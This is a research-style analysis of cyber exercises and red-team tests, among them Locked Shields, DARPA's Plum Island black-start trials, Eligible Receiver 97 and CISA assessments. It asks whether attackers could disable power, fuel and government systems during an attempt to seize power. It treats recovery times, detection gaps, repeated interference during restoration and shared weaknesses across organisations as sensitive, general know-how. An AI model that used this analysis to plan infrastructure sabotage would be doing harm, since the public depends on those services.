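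Attacks on the fuel objective did not all start together, even though the targets were known and the time was agreed. The organisers opened the objective for every team at 06:59, but the attack on one team began 36 minutes later, because a red team member might have to deal with several blue teams at once. A small group attacking many institutions would have the same difficulty unless it could automate the work, which is harder when the targets are not identical.

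Maennel also timed that team's recoveries. The team took 3 minutes and 39 seconds to stop the first spill and 6 minutes and 44 seconds to stop the second. By the end of the next day it needed only 7 seconds, even though the red team had varied its approach. The first two times are more relevant to a seizure-day attack, because a group seizing power might need to succeed only once. These times cover only stopping a spill on a test system, and cleaning up a real airport would take far longer.

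The team's account was wrong by more than an hour. Its staff reported first noticing suspicious activity at 09:00, but the scoring system shows that the first spill had stopped at 07:44. Presumably someone on the team had fixed the problem without telling the people who wrote the reports. The error is a reason to be careful with evidence from GridEx and other exercises whose organisers learn about play mainly from surveys. The episode is also a small example of a team recovering quickly despite poor coordination.

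For 2024, Tammsoo describes several recoveries but gives no times. Team P lost a machine and restored its application from a backup on another one. Team H lost control of a firewall, which filters traffic between parts of a network, and later regained it. Team F isolated its web applications so that an intruder could not get further. Its websites stayed up, but attackers could still deface them and extract data. Whether those websites "fell" depends on what they were for. A defaced ministry website could mislead the public during an attempt to take power, even though it would pass an availability check.

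The defenders caused some of the failures themselves. Team H's new security settings blocked remote access to some of its machines, and its monitoring tools slowed the network. Team P's web filter blocked legitimate users. Staff rushing to defend a real bank or utility could make the same mistakes, so the attackers might cause more disruption than they had planned, though they could not count on it.

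### What the traffic data can show

Researchers can also study recordings of traffic on the exercise networks. Two public collections come from the Partners' Run, a rehearsal held about a month before the main event. Universities and companies supply the blue teams for the rehearsal. *LSPR23* (Melella, 2024) describes the 2023 collection. *LSPR24* (2025) covers the following year and includes traffic between about 13,000 internet addresses.

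Researchers mainly use these collections to train software that recognises hostile traffic. On the 2023 data, an existing program achieved an F1 score of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hostile traffic that the program finds. The same kind of program had scored 0.984 on a private Locked Shields collection.

Detection results are worse when the exercise changes, so these scores do not show that defenders have almost solved the problem. *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (2021) used more than 100 million traffic records from the 2017, 2018 and 2019 rounds. Programs trained on one year's records missed more attacks and raised more false alarms on another year's, because both hostile and normal traffic had changed. A program that has learned to recognise one year's red team may therefore not recognise other attackers.

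The researchers also tested their programs on samples with equal amounts of hostile and normal traffic, but hostile traffic is usually rare on a real network. If 100 connections in a million are hostile, a program that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An analyst would have to check roughly a hundred alarms to find each hostile connection.

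Even perfect detection would not show that a blue team stopped the attack. To study that, researchers would need to match the traffic with when each service failed and recovered, but the public descriptions of these collections mainly cover detection. CCDCOE could release those times for each type of service without naming the teams.

### Conditions that favour the attackers

The red team's greatest advantage is its knowledge of the networks. According to Tammsoo, the blue teams have to assume that it knows every weakness in them. A member of Team F explained that fixing 19 of 20 serious flaws was therefore about as good as fixing none. Real attackers have to find the flaws, and they may spend months on an organisation without learning which computer controls the equipment they want to disable. The organisers test the scenario a month early in the Partners' Run, which presumably helps the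 red team too.

Organisers of a live-fire exercise can also give the red team access to the networks before play begins. CCDCOE's announcement of the 2026 round did not mention any such access. If the red team starts with it, its successes show only what an intruder can do once inside, and the exercise doesn't test the break-in itself, where many real attempts may fail.

The blue teams also have to defend systems that other people built. In Maennel's survey of 117 participants in the 2017 round, 52 percent said their team lacked people skilled in industrial control systems. A water company's engineers may know much less about hackers than a blue team does, but they know which pumps matter and how to run them by hand.

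The ban on disconnecting makes sense in an exercise, since a team could otherwise protect every computer by unplugging it. But a real power company might cut its office network off from its control systems and keep the electricity flowing. A red team attack that succeeded through that connection in the exercise might then fail.

Finally, the red team doesn't risk arrest. It can fail in a way that defenders notice at 08:00 and try again at 09:00, as it did with the fuelling station. A group planning to seize power could not risk such a failure. Smeets and Achberger point out that exercises rarely last more than a few days, while a real operation can take many months to get from first access to its goal. The exercise therefore leaves out almost all of the time in which defenders might discover the plotters.

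### Conditions that favour the defenders

The blue teams know when the attack will come. In 2026 they could train and get to know the systems from 13 to 21 April, before the attacks on 22 and 23 April, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). In 2024, Team P had a detailed plan for the first 30 minutes and had held two large internal exercises. Team J held weekly meetings and several full rehearsals. A national institution attacked without warning would have none of these advantages.

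Nations also choose whom to send. The four teams in the 2024 thesis had between 118 and 285 members, with each team protecting a single network. Many real hospitals and town councils have at most three security specialists, and one of them might be away on the day of an attack. The teams did include beginners. Members of Team H estimated that 60 to 70 percent of their colleagues were new, which may help to explain the team's losses, though it also cared more about giving people experience than about winning.

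The rules help the defenders too. A blue team can reset a compromised machine to its original state for a points penalty, whereas a real organisation might discover that its backup is a year old or that the intruder has damaged it. The red team also has to treat all blue teams equally, so it can't abandon a strong team to concentrate on a weak one.

It is hard to tell which set of conditions matters more. An expert team with a week's warning is much stronger than an average utility, but an attacker with a complete list of weaknesses is also much stronger than an average criminal. Nobody has measured either bias, so we can't assume they cancel out. Locked Shields is probably too pessimistic about keeping attackers out of a network, because the red team already knows the weaknesses, and probably too optimistic about noticing an intrusion in the first hour, because the defenders have been warned.

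### Why a score is not an attacker's chance of success

The design of Locked Shields is good for comparing defenders for the same reason that it is bad for measuring attackers. Suppose, as a simplification, that a team's score S is its skill d minus the difficulty a of the attacks that the organisers have arranged:

> S(P) − S(J) = (d(P) − a) − (d(J) − a) = d(P) − d(J)

The defending teams all face attacks of the same difficulty, so their ranking does not show how difficult the attacks were, which is what someone estimating the danger most wants to know. If the organisers gave the red team another month to prepare, every score might fall by 5,000 points and the ranking would stay the same.

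The defenders' scores do not seem to be mostly luck, because some participants do well repeatedly. Germany, France and Singapore were each on a top-three team in both 2025 and 2026, with different partners each time. A joint team from the University of Tartu and the Estonian Defence League won the Partners' Run in both years, according to the University of Tartu (2026). This repeated success could, however, reflect the time and money a country spends on preparation as much as its ability in a real crisis.

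Four of the 19 teams lost all their fuel at the fuelling station, but this 21 percent is not an estimate of the chance that an attack on a real fuelling station would succeed. The organisers chose the system, its weaknesses, the attackers and the time available. The number might have been zero with a less thorough red team, or 19 if the defenders had had no warning. One red team also carried out all the attacks, so the 19 results are not a sample of independent attackers.

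CCDCOE could learn more about attackers by varying the conditions they face. For example, it could withhold the list of weaknesses from half of the red team and compare how many services each half disabled. It could also leave a few networks as the blue teams found them, defended by only the usual number of staff. The results would still come from a test network, but they would show how much of the red team's success depends on its advantages. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* and the theses on Locked Shields concentrate on how defenders learn and perform, since the purpose of the exercise is to train them.

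### AI in attack and defence

Blue teams were already using AI in a small way in 2024, when the member of Team P who dealt with the simulated employees used a language model to write quick replies to them. In 2025 the organisers introduced what CCDCOE called "AI-driven narratives". In 2026 CCDCOE said that industry and academic partners had helped build AI into key parts of the exercise, but it did not specify how much of that AI was for attack and how much for defence.

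Kovacs reports that, at the end of the 2026 round, CCDCOE's director, Tõnis Saar, said the teams had been good at detecting and responding to attacks and now needed to apply the lessons in their real work, particularly as AI changes both attack and defence. Saar saw the results and his opinion is reasonable, but he gave no figures for what AI had contributed.

Mauno Pihelgas, who works for the software company Dynatrace, has given a more detailed account of the Partners' Run in March 2026, when 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks. He belonged to an AI research team with members from CCDCOE, the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse and the Netherlands Defence Academy. The team explored whether AI agents could sort large numbers of alerts, add information about the affected systems and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several machines had the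 same weakness, and the agent on each machine found it separately, at a different time. Pihelgas thinks the agents would have been much faster if the first to find it had sent that information to the others.

That experiment is relevant to common-mode failure because, if software can pass on a discovery within seconds, an attack on a shared weakness might work against the first few machines and fail against the rest. But the agents did not share what they found, so the faster response is still a prediction. Pihelgas also expects several specialised agents to be more useful than one general assistant. He may be right, but his employer sells monitoring software and published the account on its website.

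Less is publicly known about AI on the attacking side. In November 2026, CCDCOE brought AI agents into Crossed Swords, its separate exercise for attackers (Kovacs, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, 2026). The red team in Locked Shields may well use more AI in future. Other researchers test AI models directly on simulated networks, usually without a large human team defending the networks.

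Locked Shields would be an unusually good place to measure how much AI helps defenders, because every team has the same network and the same attackers. The organisers could give AI agents to eight of the 16 teams, chosen at random. With groups this small, a difference between the groups' average scores could easily be due to chance if it were less than about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the teams' scores vary). To detect a smaller difference, the organisers would need to repeat the trial for several years, and the AI models would change during that time.

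Measuring how much AI helps the attackers would require a different comparison, because a better-equipped red team that did twice as much damage to everyone would lower the scores but might not change who wins. The organisers could detect the extra damage by keeping one part of the network the same from year to year and publishing how many teams lost it.

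## Trials of restoring power on real equipment

Blue teams in Locked Shields can simply reset a compromised computer, but engineers have to restart a power grid piece by piece. A seizure-day attack requires a blackout that outlasts the response, and whether it does depends largely on how long the restart takes.

Scripted exercises measure recovery time worst, because the planners set it themselves, as they did in GridEx. In December 2016 the US Energy Department (DOE) held a tabletop exercise called Liberty Eclipse, whose scenario left some Americans without safe water, petrol or shops for up to three weeks. C4ISRNET's *DoE's Liberty Eclipse shows potential effects of cyberattack on U.S. power grid* (2017) presented this duration as an estimate by officials rather than as part of the scenario.

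Better evidence comes from Plum Island, New York, where the defence research agency DARPA built a small working grid and let a red team attack it while crews tried to restore power.

### How a black start works

Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and they normally take it from the grid. In a black start the grid is dead, so engineers begin with a generator that can start alone, usually a diesel or gas unit. Gary Seifert, an engineer who helped build the Plum Island grid, says in Sobczak's *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (2018) that any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to start it. After the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, the restart began with a single 12-megawatt generator, according to Practical Engineering's *What Is A Black Start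 Of The Power Grid?* (2022).

The crews then build a cranking path, a chain of energised lines and substations from the small generator to a larger power station. They close one breaker (a large switch) at a time and check the voltage before closing the next. They can't energise the whole route at once, because a long line that supplies hardly any customers can push the voltage too high.

They also have to add customers in small blocks to balance the load. Suppose the first generator can produce 12 megawatts and the larger station needs 7 to start. Operators might connect 2 megawatts of homes to keep the generator steady. If those homes draw 6 megawatts instead, the generator slows, and protective equipment may disconnect it and black out the whole path. This is a risk after a long outage, when heaters and refrigerators all switch on together.

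Once the larger station is running, it can supply more lines and start other stations. Crews elsewhere may have built separate live areas, known as islands. Before operators close the breaker between two islands, they must synchronise them by matching their voltage and the timing of their alternating current. GridEx participants pointed out that crews also need working communications throughout. Under NERC's mandatory standard *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, this stage ends when operators no longer have to choose which customers to reconnect next according to what keeps frequency and voltage stable.

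### The Plum Island trial of November 2018

DARPA set up the RADICS programme (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems) to develop tools for restoring power while attackers are still in the network. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) reports seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020. The first two took place in laboratories and the rest on Plum Island.

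The fourth exercise, held from 1 to 7 November 2018, is the best documented because reporters watched part of it. It was also the second phase of that year's Liberty Eclipse, which had begun with a tabletop exercise in October (DOE, 2018). More than 100 people took part. Two mock utilities, each with its own control centre, ran live lines at 13.2 kilovolts, a voltage typical of local distribution. A participant quoted by the security company Sophos counted 18 substations and two sources of generation. Red Balloon Security (2022), which tested its software in the programme, gives 17 substations and three generators, possibly because DARPA later added a third utility.

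In the scenario, the region had been without power for a month and backup batteries had run out. The energy secretary ordered Utility B to keep one derelict building supplied with power at all costs. Inflatable figures powered by electric fans showed from a distance whether the building had power. Utility B first sent workers to operate switches by hand, while Utility A built a cranking path to help it. The crews also had to restore the control networks and remove malicious software from the substations, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*.

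Over the series, DARPA allowed the red team to disrupt breakers, safety equipment, communications and the readings operators relied on. By the sixth day of the 2018 trial, the crews had restored power but were struggling to run the two utilities together, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. An attack then disabled one utility, and the building lost its supply. The participants also had to rebuild a large part of their network settings. Near the end of the trial, all seven low-voltage substations tripped and the crews had to start again, according to *The Hail Mary Plan to Restart a Hacked US Electric Grid* (Newman, 2018).

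The building had power again by the end of the seventh day, so this second recovery took at most about a day and a half. However, neither that figure nor the full week reliably measures how long restoration takes, because the red team adjusted its attacks to the crews' progress. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) explains that the red team made its attacks harder whenever the crews did too well, so the crews were "nearly foreordained" to succeed by a narrow margin. The red team had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day trial. If the crews had worked twice as fast, they would have faced more attacks and might still have finished on the last day.

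This design suited DARPA's aim of finding the limits of its tools. To measure how long restoration takes under attack, DARPA would have had to fix the attacks in advance and time several crews on the same grid, including some that faced no attack. If restoration took 10 hours without an attack and 30 with one, the threefold increase would be a more useful guide to other grids than the 30 hours.

The causes of delay are more informative than the total. Researchers spent a whole day investigating an apparent attack that turned out to be an ordinary irregularity in the grid. They often had to travel to the island to adjust their tools, which took an hour or two, including the wait for the ferry. Walter Weiss, who managed RADICS, said that in a real blackout the wait for one of the few available specialists could be days. Some tools worked but gave operators information in an awkward form. Rain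 grounded a balloon meant to show where power was flowing.

### Repeated interference

In one of the Plum Island trials, the defenders restored the grid, but it collapsed again a few moments later. Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*, which describes the episode, argues that attackers who stay in the system could extend a blackout from hours to weeks.

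A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose crews must energise *n* substations in a row and each attempt takes an hour. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*; otherwise an attack sends the crews back to the beginning. The expected number of hours is:

> E = (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

With 17 substations and a 90 percent chance of success at each attempt, restoration takes about 50 hours on average, compared with 17 if every attempt succeeds. Doubling the path to 34 substations makes restoration take about seven times as long, or about 350 hours (two weeks).

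Defenders can change both numbers. If two crews build separate islands of 17 substations each, and an attack on one can't affect the other, both will finish in about 70 hours on average. If better protection raises the chance of success at each attempt to 98 percent, a single crew can restore all 34 in about 49 hours. The length of the blackout depends heavily on whether crews can keep attackers out of the parts they have already restored. The RADICS teams practised this by checking and cleaning each substation before connecting it to the rest.

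A group carrying out a seizure-day attack would also have to maintain its access and its own communications, perhaps for days, while engineers looked for it. The red teams on Plum Island and in Locked Shields ran no risk of arrest.

### Later trials and Idaho National Laboratory's lessons

RADICS ended in 2020 with a five-day trial in which three mock utilities had to supply one another with power. Volunteers from real utilities and the National Guard operated the tools, whereas researchers had operated them in earlier rounds. This makes it more credible that utilities could use the tools in a crisis, when the inventors may be far away. But the trial was less realistic in one respect, because many participants joined online due to the pandemic, and people in a blacked-out region might not have an internet connection.

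DOE took over the approach and has run Liberty Eclipse as a full-scale exercise since 2022, according to *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026). The exercise grid is energised but disconnected from the national network.

| Trial | Length | Participants | Restoration time published |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 7 days | Over 100 people, two mock utilities | Building supplied by the end of day 7 |
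| October 2020 | 5 days | Three mock utilities, some staff online | No time in DARPA's account |
| October 2023 | Several days | Staff from six real utilities | No time in DOE's account |
| 2025 | 5 days | Over 300 people on site, three blue teams | No time in DOE's or Huffman's account |

The DOE sources for the last two rows, *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse* (2024) and *Powering Resilience* (2025), mostly describe what participants learned. The 2025 account puts attendance at over 250 people from more than 20 organisations, which is lower than Huffman's figure.

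The frankest account is *Does practice make perfect?* (Culler, 2024), by an engineer at Idaho National Laboratory, which leads the red team. It describes security staff who could see an intruder in the control equipment but did not know what this meant for the power supply or how to warn the operators. Kaber Esplin, who took part for a Utah cooperative, described the same problem in NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops This Fall* (2026), and participants in the RADICS trials had also complained of it. Some of the difficulty may come from putting people from different companies into one team, since Esplin worked alongside staff from Con Edison, a far larger utility. But DOE says that security staff and operators often don't interact even within their own companies.

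Participants also couldn't work out why some devices had stopped working. Culler sums up their reaction as "We know you bricked this device, but we don't know how." A crew with a spare could replace the device without finding the cause, but the new one might fail in the same way. DARPA notes that investigators can't yet easily extract evidence from grid devices, and that removing one from the grid to examine it is difficult. An unexplained fault can therefore delay restoration even if the repair is quick.

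The rules of the exercise make it a poor measure of an attacker's chances. The organisers gave the red team some passwords and put some of its code in place beforehand so that it could show a complete attack in a few days. Some participants considered this cheating, and some changed the passwords without the permission the rules required. Culler says that blocking the red team at the first sign of access reduces what participants learn. In a real attack, blocking the intruder that early would be the best possible result, so the exercise discourages one of the actions most likely to prevent an outage.

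### Restoration drills that operators must hold

Few grid operators would allow a simulated attack on their live systems, as the abstract of *Does practice make perfect?* points out. They do have to prepare for a black start, though, and NERC's standards set minimum requirements:

- The owner of a black-start generator must test it at least once every three years, including its ability to start without outside power.
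- A transmission operator, which runs the high-voltage lines in its area, must verify its restoration plan every five years. It may do this by simulation or by analysing real events.
- Control-room operators must have restoration training every year. Field staff with special switching duties in a restoration need at least two hours every two years.
- A reliability coordinator must hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year and invite each operator in its plan at least once every two years, under NERC's *System Restoration Coordination*.

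A field worker gets as much practice in an eight-hour day on Plum Island as in eight years at the required minimum. But the mandatory drills involve the people and plans a region would actually use, while Plum Island brings together volunteers on an unfamiliar grid. The generator tests also use real equipment, so an operator knows whether the first machine will start, but nobody tests the rest of the plan by cutting power to a city.

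The *Informational Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (NERC, 2009) gives an unusually large set of times from such drills. A nuclear power station needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it shuts down, so the regulator wanted to know how soon operators could restore outside power. NERC collected 208 results from late 2007 to the end of 2008.

| Simulated time to restore the first outside supply | Results |
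|---|---|
| 2 hours or less | 110 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 33 |
| 4 to 10 hours | 21 |
| More than 10 hours | 11 |
| Not restored, or no time reported | 33 |

More than half of the simulated restorations took two hours or less, even if all 33 in the last row are counted as failures. But operators give nuclear stations high priority, so these times are weak evidence of when most homes would have power again. In a simulation, a breaker also closes if the instructor or the software allows it. Some drills may have ended before the operators could finish, which would leave the longest times out of the table.

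The attackers do not account for the whole difference between two hours in these drills and a week on Plum Island, because the tasks were different and DARPA adjusted the attacks to fill the week.

### From an island to a region

Restoring power is faster on the test grid than it would be across a region. The substations were in trailers a short drive apart, with engineers and equipment specialists nearby. A region has much longer high-voltage lines, large power stations that may need many hours to start, millions of customers whose demand is hard to predict, and far more equipment to check. According to DARPA, if utilities lose their control systems, engineers may spend weeks building models of tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have developed software that can build these models in minutes or less on a laptop, which could remove much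 of that delay if the data are good enough.

The trials were also slower because the crews were using experimental tools on an unfamiliar grid, against attackers with every advantage the organisers could give them. In a real blackout, some areas might keep their power and supply their neighbours, so most operators wouldn't need to restart without outside power. A region also has many crews who can work in parallel.

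The number of substations is therefore a poor basis for scaling up the trial results. If restoring 18 substations took a week, it doesn't follow that restoring 1,800 would take a hundred weeks, or that a hundred times as many crews could restore them in one. A better estimate would account for the number of separate islands that a region's plan allows, the crews available for each and the time each power station needs to start. The trials could then show roughly how much an attack slows each step.

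The trials suggest that attackers who remain in a network can undo hours or days of work, but that prepared crews with expert help can still restore power to one important site within a week. They don't show whether a region would recover in days or be dark for weeks.

### When telecommunications, fuel and water fail too

Of these three services, the published accounts of Plum Island describe only the loss of communications in any detail. Michael Toecker, an engineer on RADICS, questioned in Energy Cast's *Intelligence Island* whether anyone would have internet access after so long without power. So in 2018 the researchers used local networks cut off from the internet, and the National Guard supplied radios. Later exercises have also degraded the participants' communications. These trials provide good evidence that a small team can restore power with emergency equipment, but hardly any about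 how thousands of crews would cope if they needed the same radio channels. The Department of Energy's voluntary communications drill doesn't fill this gap because, according to the department, partners agree on a time beforehand and the average drill should last about 15 minutes.

The accounts don't describe a shortage of fuel or water, and the participants returned to hotels on Long Island each evening. In a regional blackout, fuel suppliers may have no electricity for their pumps, some power stations may lack water for steam or cooling, and repair crews will need food, drinking water and petrol.

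An analyst also cannot measure the delay from each failure separately and add them up. Suppose a black-start generator has fuel for 48 hours and the crews need 30 hours to start a larger power station. If poor communications double the work to 60 hours and a tanker can refill the generator, the delay is 30 hours. If there is no tanker, the generator stops after 48 hours and the crews lose the path they have built. The delay then depends on when fuel arrives, so a trial with a full tank cannot measure it.

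The US Defense Department has held five black-start exercises, in which military bases disconnect from the commercial grid and restart their own power, according to *Why the World's Leading Organizations Run Black Start Exercises*, an article by EIS Council, a group that campaigns for stronger infrastructure. Because the exercises use real buildings, staff can discover that a generator doesn't supply the water pumps or that the telephones fail when the power does. But the exercises don't test a wider outage, since the surrounding towns keep their electricity and fuel lorries can still reach the base.

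## Red-team tests of working organisations

Most exercises start after the attacker has got in. The planners of GridEx and Cyber Storm write the break-in into the script, and the red team in Locked Shields knows the networks' weaknesses in advance. In a red-team test, the team has to break into a live network while most of the staff do their ordinary jobs. The test therefore shows whether the team can get in and whether it is detected, both of which matter for a seizure-day attack.

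Detection is harder to define than access. Security software may raise an alert that nobody reads, or a technician may spot something odd and never mention it to the security staff. Noticing an intrusion also doesn't stop it, so a useful test records both how long the defenders took to notice the intruder and how long they took to cut off the intruder's access.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held Eligible Receiver 97 from 9 to 13 June 1997 to test how the armed forces and other agencies would respond to an attack on their information systems. The red team was a few dozen people from the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence. Sobczak (2015) reports in *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* that the team could use only off-the-shelf tools and that most participants had no advance notice. The team played forces from North Korea, Iran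 and Cuba that wanted to make the United States change its policy towards those countries.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* labels the attack on national infrastructure "Simulated" and the attack on defence networks "Actual". The simulated part concerned power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight cities. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* describes it as a tabletop game that supplied events for the network test. Planners based it on an assessment of real weaknesses, but nobody cut any power. Electricity companies did not take part, so the people who knew the grid best could not say whether the attack would have worked or how soon they could have restored supply.

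In the live part of the exercise, the NSA team broke into many military computers, changed and removed data, and interrupted email and telephone service. Few red teams are allowed to cause such disruption on a working network.

Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, found evidence in declassified papers that the exercise had a third part. Role-players hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included hostages at a satellite tracking station. Officials had to deal with these events and the network attack at the same time, as they might during an attempt to take power. But Martelle could not establish how much the computer failures hampered their response to the physical attacks.

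Keith Abernethy, who led the selection of the red team's targets, said in the after-action video that the defenders were "on the run by the third day". He added that the attackers had used only about 30 percent of what they could have used. According to Sobczak, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supports the military's networks, then took months to fully restore its systems.

Those months are a poor guide to how long an outage would last, because a network can carry messages again long before engineers have repaired every computer, and because the agency was working in peacetime. The Joint Staff's briefing does not record how long any service was down. It also omits the number of computers the team tried and failed to enter, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

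### How officials and sceptics have read the exercise

John Hamre, then deputy defence secretary, concluded that American infrastructure was "wide open to disruption". In July 1998 he said that the Pentagon had not let the attackers black out the country, but had required them to prove that they could. George Smith objected in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the Pentagon had refused to publish the proof. He also thought the emergency-telephone scenario naive, because its planners assumed that a false message would make the public panic.

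Much of the later evidence comes from people who took part. Michael Sare, who led the red team, obtained several papers through a freedom of information request, and he and Abernethy wanted to use the exercise as a public warning, according to Martelle. The University of Maryland University College's *Newly declassified video sheds light on 1997 secret war game* (2017) announced the first public showing of the after-action video. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) added more papers, including a report on the strain the Defense Department faced as its technical staff shrank and the number of systems it had to protect grew.

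The papers support the officials' account of the military networks, although some later versions exaggerate it. Security Magazine wrote that the red team had penetrated the "entire defense establishment's network", while the Joint Staff claimed only "many computer systems". Smith's objection about the power grid still stands, because an assessment can correctly identify a way into a utility and still be wrong about whether an attack would cause a blackout.

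Official reports can also understate what attackers could do. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, told Sobczak that when a red team wins too quickly in a military exercise, organisers often restart play and restrict the attackers so that other training can continue. The after-action report may then omit how much the attackers could have disrupted.

Officials also struggled to decide who should respond. Byron, a Marine Corps general, wrote in the memo *Observation Report* that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country, and the answer determined whether the police or the military had jurisdiction. The same difficulty arose in February 1998, when real intruders entered military computers. The Joint Staff could not rule out a foreign state until the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-olds in California. The Joint Staff thought the incident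 confirmed the exercise's findings about poor detection. This is reasonable, but the teenagers had done no damage, so their break-in does not show that they could have disabled the networks.

### CISA's recent tests

CISA runs red-team assessments of companies and public bodies, mostly at their own request. A few insiders, called trusted agents, know about the test and can tell the team which systems to target. The table covers five organisations that CISA has published results for but not named.

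| Organisation | Time before defenders noticed | How far the team got |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organisation (tested in 2022) | Did not notice in three months | Several sites, but neither of its two target systems |
| Federal agency (tested in 2023) | Did not notice in five months, until CISA told them | The agency's most sensitive servers and a partner organisation |
| Infrastructure organisation (published in 2024) | Noticed after CISA reported a flaw | Some sensitive business systems |
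| Government body (published in 2026) | Did not notice | All its target business systems |
| Water utility (published in 2026) | Isolated the first computers within 2 to 20 minutes | Business systems, after insiders gave it access |

The last two tests make the best comparison, because CISA ran them at the same time and with similar methods. Starks reports that defenders at the water utility isolated the first three computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. This stopped the break-in, so trusted agents gave the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed, which let it test the remaining defences.

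Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that the team eventually took full control of both office networks, though at the utility it needed this help first. At the utility, it could also read every employee's email. When it reached a computer on the edge of the network that controls the plant, the defenders noticed again and isolated the machine. The utility was therefore good at keeping intruders out but much weaker against one who was already inside. A real attacker might have tried another way in, but the staff would have been alert by then.

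The government body received alerts too, but its analysts did not act on them. Thousands of false alarms, some with higher severity ratings, obscured the real ones. According to Cybersecurity Dive, staff in the organisation's several security centres did not talk to each other or see each other's tools. The red team read the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed the intrusion, and nobody had.

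WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, rather than a bigger budget. WaterISAC is the water industry's warning centre and has an interest in good news about utilities, but CISA gave similar reasons. A comparison of one utility with one government body cannot show that the water sector is better defended than government.

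CISA's 2023 test of a large federal agency had a similar result to the 2026 test of the government body. The team gave the defenders no notice and worked for five months before telling the security centre what it had done. Yet the agency's staff and software had detected parts of the intrusion. Security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the network without the security centre knowing. CISA had also told the trusted agents about one of the flaws it had used to get in, and the agency took more than two weeks to fix it.

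In both government tests, scattered teams failed to combine what they knew. Cyber Storm players also found this difficult, but the red-team tests are better evidence of the problem because nobody designed a scenario to produce it. After the federal agency's test, CISA worked with its staff for about three months, and they became measurably faster at responding to known techniques. Poor detection at one organisation may therefore be quite easy to improve, and a test result can soon be out of date.

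The case in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, shows how much a warning can help. The red team's first attempt to get in failed, but it then found another way in. CISA reported the flaw to the organisation, and the defenders began to search. They took the affected website offline and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they cut off much of the team's access, until it had a lasting foothold on only four computers. The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders should stand down so that the test could continue, so it is not known whether the defenders would have removed the team completely.

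In a real attack, the organisation would have had to shut down an important server and interrupt hundreds of systems to remove the intruders. An attacker who cannot disable a service directly might still force the defenders to suspend it, although the defenders would choose the time and could prepare.

The 2022 test shows why an organisation should not be judged by its reputation. CISA considered the organisation's defences mature, but they did not detect the red team in three months. The team then staged 13 conspicuous events to provoke a response. Most drew no reported reaction, though in one case someone isolated a computer and sent it for examination. An extra login check did keep the team out of one target system, and the team ran out of time before it could reach the other.

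### What the tests leave out

Only one of the five organisations noticed the intrusion without help from CISA. Even if CISA had picked the five at random, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1 percent to 72 percent. The sample is also far from random. An organisation that asks for a test may care more about security than most, or may already suspect a problem.

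CISA can test federal agencies without their permission, which avoids this bias, but it still chooses which results to publish. Starks describes public reports on the tests as rare. CISA publishes them to teach lessons, so it seems more likely to report a test with a striking failure than an uneventful one.

Some test conditions help the red team and others help the defenders. CISA's team has permission and can ask insiders for access when it gets stuck. But it reports dangerous flaws to the organisation, as it did in the 2024 case, while a real intruder would keep quiet. It also has to finish within months, while a patient attacker could wait longer for someone to make a mistake.

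The tests' largest omission is the effect of an attack. CISA's teams do not shut down the services they reach, and one team's simulated ransomware left every file intact. (Only two of the nine employees who saw it reported it to the security staff.) In the 2024 case and at the water utility, the teams looked for a way to reach industrial equipment, but neither took control of it. The tests therefore provide direct evidence about access, the first step in a seizure-day attack, but very little about whether access would let someone stop a service at a chosen hour.

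### From one target to many

Even if CISA published a reliable success rate for single targets, it would not give the chance of success against many. Multiplying the rate by itself for each extra target assumes that the organisations are independent, and the tests contain evidence that they are not. Both organisations in the 2026 pair lacked the same safeguard for their cloud accounts. CISA said its red team had never seen an organisation use it during an assessment, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). A weakness that common could help an attacker get into many organisations with much the same work. Organisations are also connected, and the team in the 2023 test used such a connection to get from one federal body into another.

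Connections can help the defenders too. A utility that catches an intruder within two minutes can warn others through WaterISAC so they can search their own networks for the same signs. The attackers might then lose access to organisations that had not noticed them. Real attackers have disrupted many small targets in one sector, such as water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities on 26 and 27 July 2026, according to the security company Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities*. A seizure-day attack would also have to disable national institutions with different systems and much larger security teams.

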